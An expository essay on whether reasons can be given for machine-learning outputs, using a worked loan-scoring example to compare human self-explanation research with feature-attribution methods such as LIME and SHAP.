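# Can reasons be given for what a machine-learning model recommends?

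## What does a model compute, and what would a reason for its output be?

Machine learning is a way of programming computers from examples. Developers choose a general form of calculation and a procedure that adjusts its details to fit past data. The resulting model takes in facts about a new case and returns a number, a category or a piece of text. Banks, employers, schools and company boards use these outputs when making decisions about people and money. The people affected often want to know the reasons for a decision. Attempts to answer them have produced a branch of computer science called explainable AI, and a debate among philosophers and lawyers about what would count as an answer.

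A director might vote for her company to buy a competitor after management runs the figures through a model that recommends the purchase. If a shareholder later asks her why, she can report the model's output, but she cannot name anything about the deal that made it a good one. Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, lists investment decisions and the testing of corporate strategy among directors' reported uses of AI in *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*. Bell asks how a director could independently assess advice whose reasoning nobody can know.

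Suppose a man applies online for a small loan. The bank's model estimates his risk of default at 55%, and the bank lends to nobody above 30%, so it refuses him. He asks why, and the bank replies that his score was too high.

The director received a recommendation, which is a model's output offered to someone whose job is to decide. The applicant may have received an automated decision, which takes effect on a person without a human having really made it. Banks use both. According to ECB Banking Supervision, the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, credit-scoring models support human decision-makers, although banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans.

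### From features to a score to a decision

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay, but cannot observe this in advance. It can observe other facts about the applicant, such as income or length of credit history, and these are the model's inputs, or features. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) uses a loan-risk system as his standard example. A learning algorithm correlates earlier applicants' personal data with their repayment records, and the resulting model estimates a new applicant's risk from their data.

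*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how this fitting works for a neural network. The network consists of many small units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Developers choose the layout, but training determines the final weights. Starting from initial weights, a program runs past cases with known outcomes through the network, measures how far the outputs are from those outcomes, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Developers then test the network on cases kept out of training and put it to use if it predicts those well. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. ECB Banking Supervision examined a sample of banks and found none that let a model keep learning after deployment.

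A model for the refused applicant can be far smaller than this. Suppose that it contains five numbers. Every applicant starts with an estimated default risk of 10%. Low income adds 10 percentage points, and high use of existing credit adds 10. If both apply, the model adds a further 20, which statisticians call an interaction term because it depends on the combination. A short credit history adds 5. As a formula, with each letter standing for 1 if the mark applies and 0 if it does not:

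risk = 10 + 10 × I + 10 × U + 20 × I × U + 5 × H

The applicant has all three features, so his score is 10 + 10 + 10 + 20 + 5 = 55%. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 30%, so it refuses him. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight kinds of applicant, so a table with eight rows can list the model's score for each.

| Marks that apply | Estimated default risk | Decision at a limit of 30% |
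|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Approve |
| Short history | 15% | Approve |
| Low income | 20% | Approve |
| High credit use | 20% | Approve |
| Low income, short history | 25% | Approve |
| High credit use, short history | 25% | Approve |
| Low income, high credit use | 50% | Refuse |
| All three | 55% | Refuse |

The lender sets the 30% limit, which does not come from the data. If the limit were 60%, the model would give this applicant the same score, but he would get his loan. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe the threshold as the decision maker's choice of how much error to accept, and they regard that choice as an ethical one. If the estimate of 55% is accurate, 45 of every 100 people with this applicant's features would have repaid, and the lender turns all of them away. The estimate may also be inaccurate,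 because lenders have only a model's approximation of the true probabilities, and the feature values on file can be wrong.

### Why reading every number may not be enough

A reader can follow the five-number model without special tools. It resembles the linear regression that *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) uses as its example of an intelligible model. Each variable in that regression stands for something in the world, and a reader can read its effect directly from the formula.

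Models in use can be much larger. *CADENCE* (2026) describes PRAGMA, a family of networks with between 10 million and 1 billion fitted numbers. Its developers trained it on 24 billion banking events from 26 million customers and adapted it to credit scoring, among other tasks. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports a network for predicting credit default that is deployed across more than 100 million users. Boosting ensembles, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, are still more common. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) calls them the de facto standard, though in its comparison TabPFN-3, a general-purpose pre-trained model, did better on average without any tuning to the task.

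*How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* separates three kinds of opacity, which come from corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the character of the algorithms themselves. Disclosure can address secrecy, and training or expert help can address illiteracy. Neither is enough for the third kind, because the developers of a large network already have every weight and still cannot usefully explain how it reached a given output.

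Zednik gives two explanations for this. First, the weights interact nonlinearly, so the effect of changing one depends on the others and on the input, and no weight has a fixed meaning. Second, networks learn to represent abstract properties that do not correspond to individual weights. In the loan model, a single number, 20, represents the combination of low income and high credit use. A large network might capture the same pattern through thousands of weights, many of which also serve other patterns. A list of the weights would contain the pattern, but a reader could not see it there. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) similarly holds that a doctor who inspected the millions of weights in a diagnostic network would learn nothing about its reasoning.

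It is also hard to understand how training produced a model's weights. Stein and Raidl distinguish this problem from not knowing what patterns the finished model has encoded, and argue that full access to the training process does not remove it. The outcome depends sensitively on the initial weights and the training data, and each adjustment affects the next. Because these properties are part of how networks learn, they suggest that some of the opacity may be irreducible.

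A system can be opaque to one person and not to another. Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, that a system is opaque to a person who does not know all of its relevant elements, and adds that the relevant elements differ with the person's role. An engineer repairing the loan system needs to know its internal variables, while a clerk who types in applications needs to know what the fields mean. This is compatible with the objection in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) that people exaggerate how far technical opacity rules out useful disclosure. An institution can publish what it built a system to predict and which data it used, and outsiders can scrutinise both without tracing the system's calculations. The objection is right about such disclosures, but they concern the system in general, and the refused applicant would learn little from them about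 his own 55%.

### Three senses of "why"

Suppose the bank gives the applicant its formula. He now knows everything about the calculation, but he may still feel that nobody has answered his question. Someone who asks "why" may be asking for a cause, a motivating reason or a justifying reason.

A cause is what produced the output or the act. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to a decision. A justifying reason, which philosophers usually call "normative", is a consideration that really counts in favour of the decision, whether or not it motivated anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a justifying reason for it. If she introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that justifying reason still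 exists, but her motivating reason does not justify the tax.

The three kinds of reason differ in Shakespeare's Othello. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing. From his own point of view, her supposed infidelity motivates him. Nothing justifies the killing, since she has been faithful, leaving aside whether infidelity could ever justify it.

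In the loan case, "the interaction term raised the score" correctly states a cause, since the score is 55% with the term and would have been 35% without it. The lender would have refused the applicant at 35% too, so a cause of the score need not have made a difference to the decision. To justify the refusal, the lender would have to establish several further things that the formula does not. People with both low income and high credit use would have to default more often than either mark alone suggests, and the pattern would have to hold for applicants like this one. Both marks would have to be true of him. A likely default would have to be a proper ground for refusing a loan, and a limit of 30% would have to be defensible.

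If someone dropped a digit when entering the applicant's income, the causal account would still be correct, because the model did receive "low income" and did add the points. But his income is not low, so the supposed justification fails, as Othello's did.

Motivating reasons belong to whoever decided. If a loan officer looked at the file and refused, "the score was over our limit" may be an honest statement of her reason. If the bank's software issued the refusal by itself, nobody weighed this man's case, and the nearest motivating reasons are those of the people who adopted the model and set the limit. The director, like the loan officer, made a decision, and "the model recommended it" may be her motivating reason. A justifying reason would have to be something else, perhaps a fact about the price or the target's business, or good evidence that the model's recommendations on such deals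 are reliable.

Researchers have not settled which of these an explanation of AI should supply. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) asks whether such an explanation should follow the pattern of explanatory or motivating reasons in humans, given that AI systems presumably lack mental states. Much of the technical work aims to identify causes, and calling them "reasons" can obscure that.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

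Even an explanation meant only to report causes can be convincing but wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set the terms that most later work uses. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process by which the model reached its output, while a plausible explanation convinces people. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

The applicant's short credit history added only 5 points to his score, and without it he would still have scored 50%. Yet if the bank told him "we refused you because your credit history is short", he would probably believe it, since lenders often say such things. A complete printout of every multiplication in a billion-weight network would be perfectly faithful to the computation, but it would convince nobody.

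The risk is greatest with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that add a text generator trained on human-written explanations. This training rewards explanations that resemble human ones, but does not guarantee that they match the model's calculation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal, as a further quality to measure separately.

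The separation matters because an unfaithful explanation can be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model worked. Asking people whether an explanation seems right also cannot test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not already understand the model.

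An explanation that simplifies a model's calculation must lose information, so it will depart from the model on some inputs and cannot be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, so that an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or group of similar inputs but not for another.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) separates explanations of a whole mechanism from explanations of a single instance. The formula explains the entire loan model, while the statement "Low income and high credit use together account for 40 of your 55 points" explains one output. With a model this simple, anyone who has the formula can work out the explanation of each refusal in advance. With a large network, a method may describe one output fairly well but describe the model's behaviour on other inputs poorly.

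### What people want an explanation for

How good an explanation must be depends on what someone wants to use it for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes justification, recourse and contestability.

Justification, in their sense, concerns whether an institution may use the model at all, for everyone it will affect. It depends partly on reliability, which experts assess mainly from the model's overall record of predictions, and partly on moral questions, including whether the model treats groups fairly and measures what it should. Developers and institutions must provide this justification. On this approach, a good record can justify trust in a model even if nobody can follow its calculations, although a good record in testing may not last when conditions change. Recourse concerns what a person can change to get a better decision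 next time, and it assumes that the past decision was in order. A challenge, which Huang and Grote discuss as contestability, starts from the suspicion that the past decision was wrong. The person and the institution are adversaries in a challenge, and the institution may have little wish to help.

In the loan example, the same arithmetic can serve two different purposes. If the applicant pays off enough debt to lose the "high credit use" mark, his score falls to 25% and he qualifies next time, which is called recourse. If he proves that his income was never low, correcting the record also brings the score to 25%, but in this case the refusal rested on an error, so he has grounds to challenge it. A regulator can't determine from either calculation whether the bank should be using the model.

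The director does not fit this scheme well, because she needs to justify one decision and Huang and Grote tie justification to the model as a whole. They note that others believe justification must convey the reasons for the particular case. Huang and Grote also set aside, as a harder problem, decisions in which a human has the final say. A lender can compare thousands of past scores with what borrowers went on to do, but a board buys few companies, and a record of good predictions on other firms' deals would not settle whether this acquisition was worth its price.

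## Do people give the real reasons for their own decisions?

If a loan officer turns an applicant down in person, he can ask her why, and she will probably have an answer. Many people who want explanations from models take this kind of exchange as the standard. But her answer is partly a report about her own mind, and psychologists have found that people can get such reports wrong without noticing.

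### Reports about one's own mind

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed earlier experiments and added several of their own. They typically varied one thing, measured whether it changed people's responses, and then asked people whether it had influenced them. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

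In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were expected to think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the prompted answers rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

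People also reported influences that had not affected them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, and removed a graphic description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to how moved the readers were, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the passage's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would plausibly cause them, rather than by remembering what happened in their minds. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, people will often be right when the real cause is obvious. A loan officer who says she rejected an applicant because he already had too much debt may well be right. She is less likely to mention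 that he was badly dressed, even if that affected her decision.

The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. In many cases the hidden influence was only part of the cause, so people may have been right that something else mattered more. In the detergent study, about half of the prompted answers would have been given without the cues, and a student who said "my mother uses it" may have been telling the truth.

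Later critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also found that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests, and when they reanalyzed one later experiment, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. They recommended studying when people have such access, which seems right. Nisbett and Wilson had tested only answers that people gave seconds or minutes after the event, and they did not claim that people could never be accurate.

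### Defending a choice one did not make

Comparisons between groups can show that many people are wrong about their reasons, but not which people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to identify individuals who were wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

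Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including every switch they said afterwards they had suspected, the figure was no more than 26%. They did not notice more often when the two faces looked less alike. They noticed more often when they could take as long as they wanted to choose, but no group noticed more than 27% of the switches at the time.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the substituted face had, which cannot have been the reason for their original choice. But others described the face they had originally picked, even while holding the wrong photograph. Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed such a switch.

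The same laboratory found similar results in computer versions of the task, where people detected between 19% and 37% of switches. It also tested shoppers in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), secretly swapping jams and teas after they had chosen one. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, and they missed at least half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, a lack of motivation does not seem to explain these results. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to investments and pensions.

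These experiments show that a person can sincerely and confidently give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, but not how often this happens when nobody is deceiving them. Johansson and colleagues had no doubt that most participants would have noticed the switches if told to look for them. A director who has spent a month on an acquisition is unlikely to forget which company she voted to buy, though she may still be mistaken about what persuaded her.

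### What a stated reason is good for

This evidence seriously undermines reasons as reports of what caused a decision, but reasons have other uses. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports, so a person who gives one makes a commitment about other cases. Suppose the loan officer says, "I refused him because he has a low income and uses most of his credit." She can later change her mind, but if she approves the next applicant with both features, she owes someone an explanation for the difference.

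The commitment may also affect her later behaviour. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, draws on philosophical work about "mindshaping", the idea that people who attribute a belief or reason to themselves often regulate their thoughts and actions to fit it. If so, a reason that described the first decision poorly may describe later ones better.

Stating a reason also lets other people check its premises. The applicant can produce a payslip to show that his income is not low. A reviewer can check whether people with both features default more often, and whether the officer has treated similar applicants the same way. These checks are possible whether or not the stated reason is what motivated her. A shopper who praised the right-hand stockings for their fine weave was probably wrong about why she chose them, but anyone could test her claim about the weave by looking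 at the other three pairs.

China Justice Observer's *Chinese Judges Learning How to Write Reasons for Judgment* describes some judges who write as little as possible, because a longer judgment makes it easier for the parties and the appeal court to find mistakes.

The protection fails when a respectable argument conceals a bad influence. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) reports experiments in which factors outside the law could influence serving Chinese judges, who might then use a range of legal techniques to rationalise the result. Each step of such a judgment might survive review. Judges may also omit a respectable influence. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most said that precedent played at most a marginal role. Yet *Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann,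 2021) reports an experiment in which precedent significantly influenced judges. They typically read the earlier cases before the statutes and spent more time on them, but rarely mentioned them. Finding such an influence takes an experiment or a comparison of many decisions, because a reviewer who reads one judgment at a time would have trouble detecting it.

### Does having to write reasons change the decision?

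Courts hope that the duty to give reasons will improve decisions as well as record them. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* describes the expectation that writing out reasons, and the accountability this brings, will make judges deliberate more and follow legal norms more strictly, although judges decide many cases without giving reasons.

Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, ran an experiment with serving Chinese judges. He exposed some judges to information designed to give them negative feelings about a defendant. Some had to write down their reasons before deciding, while others went straight to the decision. The information had significantly less effect on the judges who wrote first.

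Liu's other two studies complicate this result. In one, a compulsory period of deliberation reduced bias by a similar amount, so the benefit may come from taking time to think, whether or not the judge writes anything. In the other, judges delegated the writing, as some do with their clerks, and this reinforced their biases. It therefore seems to matter when reasons are written and who writes them. These findings offer little support for a director voting first and having her staff draft the reasons afterwards.

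More general research on accountability has found something similar. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed it in 1999 and concluded that expecting to justify oneself improves thinking only under fairly particular conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it. The audience should be well informed and interested in how they reached the decision, and they should not know its views. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards it, and when they have already committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did.

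### Is there a double standard for machines?

If people explain themselves this badly, it may seem unfair to demand more of a model, as Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018). They cite official proposals that explanations should describe a model's inner workings, and a House of Lords committee that was prepared to delay the use of neural networks in some areas until they could be explained thoroughly. Nobody asks a judge to describe the activity in her brain. She explains a sentence by citing a few beliefs and aims, and she may say how much weight she gave each factor, but how her mind arrived at those weights remains obscure. Appeal courts are also reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that a model's explanation should be at the same level as a person's,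 and should mainly tell people which factors counted and how much.

In three experiments, people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The Psychologist quotes the researchers' view that we "delude ourselves to understand" other people. Huang and Grote describe recent critics in the policy debate who say that a right to explanation would require far more transparency than service industries or public bodies now provide.

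Zerilli and colleagues want the standard to depend on the stakes, rather than be low everywhere, whether a person or a machine is deciding. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) similarly observes that people must justify themselves very thoroughly in legal and safety-critical settings but much less so elsewhere. Zerilli and colleagues also accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

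Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for a double standard. The first uses the Boeing 737 Max that crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. Its control system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know about the reliance on a single sensor. An explanation that the system "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this would leave that out. Designers can usually inspect and change an algorithm much more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold algorithms to a higher standard by default.

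This is convincing for faults that engineers can find and repair. It is less helpful for a large neural network, because the aircraft's system followed rules that people had written. It also concerns what investigators need, while Zerilli and colleagues mostly discuss what to tell the people affected by a decision.

The second argument concerns models that are hard to describe in terms of beliefs and reasons. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine an image classifier that detects dogs by multiplying and dividing powers of pixel values. Its calculation may predict dogs accurately without matching anything a person could call a belief about dogs. A second program could approximate the calculation in ordinary language, but nobody could verify that the approximation was faithful. They conclude that we must explain the model's design instead. This identifies a real weakness in Zerilli and colleagues'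 proposal, which assumes that human-style explanations will be available. But explaining the design may not help much either, because a full description of it can be just as unintelligible. The argument is therefore a better reason to be cautious about using such a model than to expect a good explanation of it.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that models may be as transparent as people but says their hidden processes are less predictable. Human minds developed slowly and work in broadly similar ways, while models differ in their data, design and goals. Even human prejudice is fairly familiar, Hill argues, whereas a model might discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. People can also be wrong about how others behave, though. In experiments Nisbett and Wilson describe, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present,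 yet outsiders who heard about the experiments predicted that this would make no difference. Still, once psychologists discover such a tendency, they can look for it in people generally, but a fault that auditors find in one bank's model may not exist in another's.

Unlike a model, a person can also be questioned and held to an answer. Zerilli and colleagues address part of this point, replying that we threaten people with dismissal or disgrace because people have bad incentives, and that a machine has none to correct. That reply covers punishment but not questioning. The loan officer can hear that the income figure was wrong, admit that her reason no longer applies, and reconsider. She can also say what she will do in the next case. Peters argues that people often regulate themselves to fit the reasons they give, whereas a program that explains a model's output does not make the model conform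 to its explanation. He claims only that this sometimes makes a human decision more transparent and trustworthy, and the bank could partly make up for the difference by publishing a rule and changing the model whenever it broke that rule.

Asking people why they acted is a poor way to discover the causes. The researchers who studied bystanders asked participants subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly whether other people had influenced them, and the participants always denied it. The causes of a model's output are easier to test. If the bank keeps the model and the applicant's data, it can change one feature, run the calculation again and see whether the output changes. It can't repeat a loan officer's decision in this way, because she would remember the applicant. Whether a language model's own account of its reasoning is more reliable than hers is a separate question.

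People therefore have no general claim to be more transparent than machines, but that does not mean the same kind of explanation is enough for both. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, proposes that the final decision must be explained, and that an opaque model may support it if a human can explain the decision without referring to the model. A loan officer could do this by checking the applicant's debts and income herself, and a director by finding her own grounds for the price. When software refuses the loan automatically, the bank has only the model's output to explain.

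## What does a list of the most important inputs tell you?

The usual way to explain a single output is to list the inputs behind it and give each a number for its share. Researchers call this a feature attribution. For the refused applicant, the list might be "low income 20, high credit use 20, short credit history 5". A loan officer might give much the same list, so people tend to read the two in the same way. But the several ways of calculating the numbers can give different results, even for a model as small as this one.

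### LIME fits a simple formula to nearby cases

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which needs no access to a model's inner workings. It makes many altered copies of the case in question, runs the model on each and records the outputs. It then fits a linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

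Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for an altered copy z, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z gets further from the original. LIME also limits the number of inputs in the formula so that a person can read it. The formula's coefficients are the explanation.

A minimal version for the loan applicant uses only the copies that differ from him by one mark. He would score 25% without the low income, 25% without the high credit use, and 50% without the short history. The linear formula that fits those three scores and his own 55% has coefficients of 30, 30 and 5. It is exact for these four cases, but it predicts a risk of −10% for an applicant with no marks, whom the model scores at 10%. Ribeiro and colleagues claim only that the formula matches the model near the case, so this does not count as an error.

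However, someone has to decide what "near" means. If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, the coefficients become 20, 20 and 5, and the formula puts the applicant at 50% instead of 55%. With many inputs, LIME draws its copies at random, so a second run may produce a different list. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case, no linear formula may be faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result.

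### SHAP divides up a difference

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation among a group's members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP. The features take the place of the group's members, and the rule divides among them the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, or baseline.

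Suppose the baseline is an applicant with no marks, who scores 10%, which leaves 45 points to divide among the three marks. We can add the marks to this applicant one at a time until we reach the man the bank refused. Low income adds 10 points if it comes before high credit use, but 30 if it comes after, because the interaction term is then added too. Every order accounts for all 45 points but may divide them differently. Shapley's rule averages the points each mark adds over all six possible orders. Low income comes before high credit use in three orders and after it in the other three, so its share is 20 points. High credit use also gets 20, and the short history gets 5.

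The general formula for the share of feature i, out of n features, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values, so the last bracket is what feature i adds to the score when it joins S. The fraction is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

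Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only attribution of its kind with three properties: the shares and the baseline score add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are reasonable rules for dividing something up, but they do not make the division a fact about the model. The loan formula contains a single interaction term of 20 points, and income gets half of them because the method averages over the orders, not because the formula assigns them to income.

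Calculating Shapley values exactly soon takes a lot of computation, since 20 features have more than a million subsets. For tree ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact values more efficiently. For other models, the software usually estimates the values by sampling. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, is one of the most widely used.

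### Compared with whom?

The bank could just as well compare the applicant with someone who has a low income but no other marks against them. That person scores 20%, so there are 35 points to divide. Both have low incomes, so income gets nothing, high credit use gets 30 and the short history gets 5.

| What the numbers describe | Low income | High credit use | Short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley shares of the 45 points between him and an applicant with no marks | 20 | 20 | 5 |
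| Shapley shares of the 35 points between him and an applicant with low income only | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Linear fit to applicants who differ from him by one mark | 30 | 30 | 5 |

Each row is the right answer to some question. If the applicant wants to know what separates him from a customer with a clean file, the answer is 20, 20 and 5. If he wants to know why the bank approved his neighbour, who earns just as little, income can't be part of the answer. If he wants to know how far his score would fall if he lost one mark and kept the others, he needs the linear fit.

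He could easily take his 20-point share for credit use as the effect of paying off his debts. He would then expect a new score of 35%, still above the bank's limit, but he would actually score 25% and get the loan. The zero for income would mislead him too, because he would have qualified if his income had not been low.

SHAP software usually averages over a sample of people instead of using one person. If half of the sample had no marks and half had only low income, the baseline would be 15% and the shares would be 10, 25 and 5. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) applies this to lenders' reasons for refusals, comparing each applicant with people who passed. It warns that shares can add up exactly even if the comparison group is inappropriate.

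Another choice is how to fill in the features that are not yet in the set S, since the model needs a value for each. The software can draw these values from the whole sample, or draw only values that are consistent with the applicant's features already in S. Suppose a model uses only income, scoring low earners at 20% and everyone else at 10%. Half of all applicants are low earners, and they all live in one district, where nobody else lives. A low earner's score is 5 points above the average of 15%. If the software draws from the whole sample, income gets all 5 points. If it draws only consistent values, the district predicts the score as well as income does, so each gets 2.5 points, even though the model never uses the district.

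*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a tension between being true to the model and being true to the data. Someone who wants to know whether a bank's model uses applicants' addresses should ignore the link between address and other features. But this can mean running the model on combinations of features that no real applicant has, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two approaches agree only if the features are independent, which facts about people rarely are.

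### When methods give different lists

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same output, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Most were worried when two methods picked out different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the applicant, but they did not expect the numbers to match.

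The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that classified defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings. The methods generally disagreed more on a dataset with 20 features for each of 1,000 German loan applicants. They disagreed even more for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

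Some of this disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, as in the loan example. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, and that choosing between them means choosing between sets of assumptions. They want researchers to report those assumptions, and they offer a ten-item checklist. This would help users who know which question they are asking, but Krishna and colleagues found that few do. They showed conflicting explanations to academics and industry practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

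Later work found the same problem in lending and clarified which parts of an attribution are stable. In the credit-risk models of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall, but LIME's top feature came eleventh under SHAP. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) kept a classifier fixed and grouped one of its inputs, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class and had a large change in their SHAP numbers. The ranking of features hardly changed. LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the same calculation. A bank can therefore tell an applicant "income was the largest factor" more reliably than "income contributed 20 points", at least if it always uses the same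 method.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. Users would then not have to choose between methods, but *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can agree without either being faithful to the model. Changing a feature and measuring the effect is a better test of faithfulness. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with features inside a model and found that SHAP's rankings did not match the measured effects.

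### What the numbers cannot reveal

An applicant may mistake a Shapley share for the effect of a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, no other way of reading the share would give her that effect either. The proof considers a user who wants to know how the output would respond to a change in one feature, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower the estimated risk. She sees only the attribution and has to choose between the two possibilities.

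The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when the features do not interact, each one gets the share it would get on its own. Whatever rule the user follows, her worst-case chance of being right when the first possibility is true and her worst-case chance when the second is true add up to at most 1, which she could achieve by tossing a coin.

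A model whose only input is income shows why an attribution may not tell you how the score responds to a small change. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If both are 40%, income gets zero, whether a small rise in his income would sharply lower the score, raise it or leave it unchanged. The full proof extends this to many inputs by keeping the model the same near the applicant and changing it further away until the attribution takes any chosen value.

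The theorem applies only when inputs can take many values and the model is flexible enough to be altered in this way, as most neural networks are, so it does not cover linear models or the loan formula with its three yes-or-no marks. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and the slope of the model's output sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did on images.

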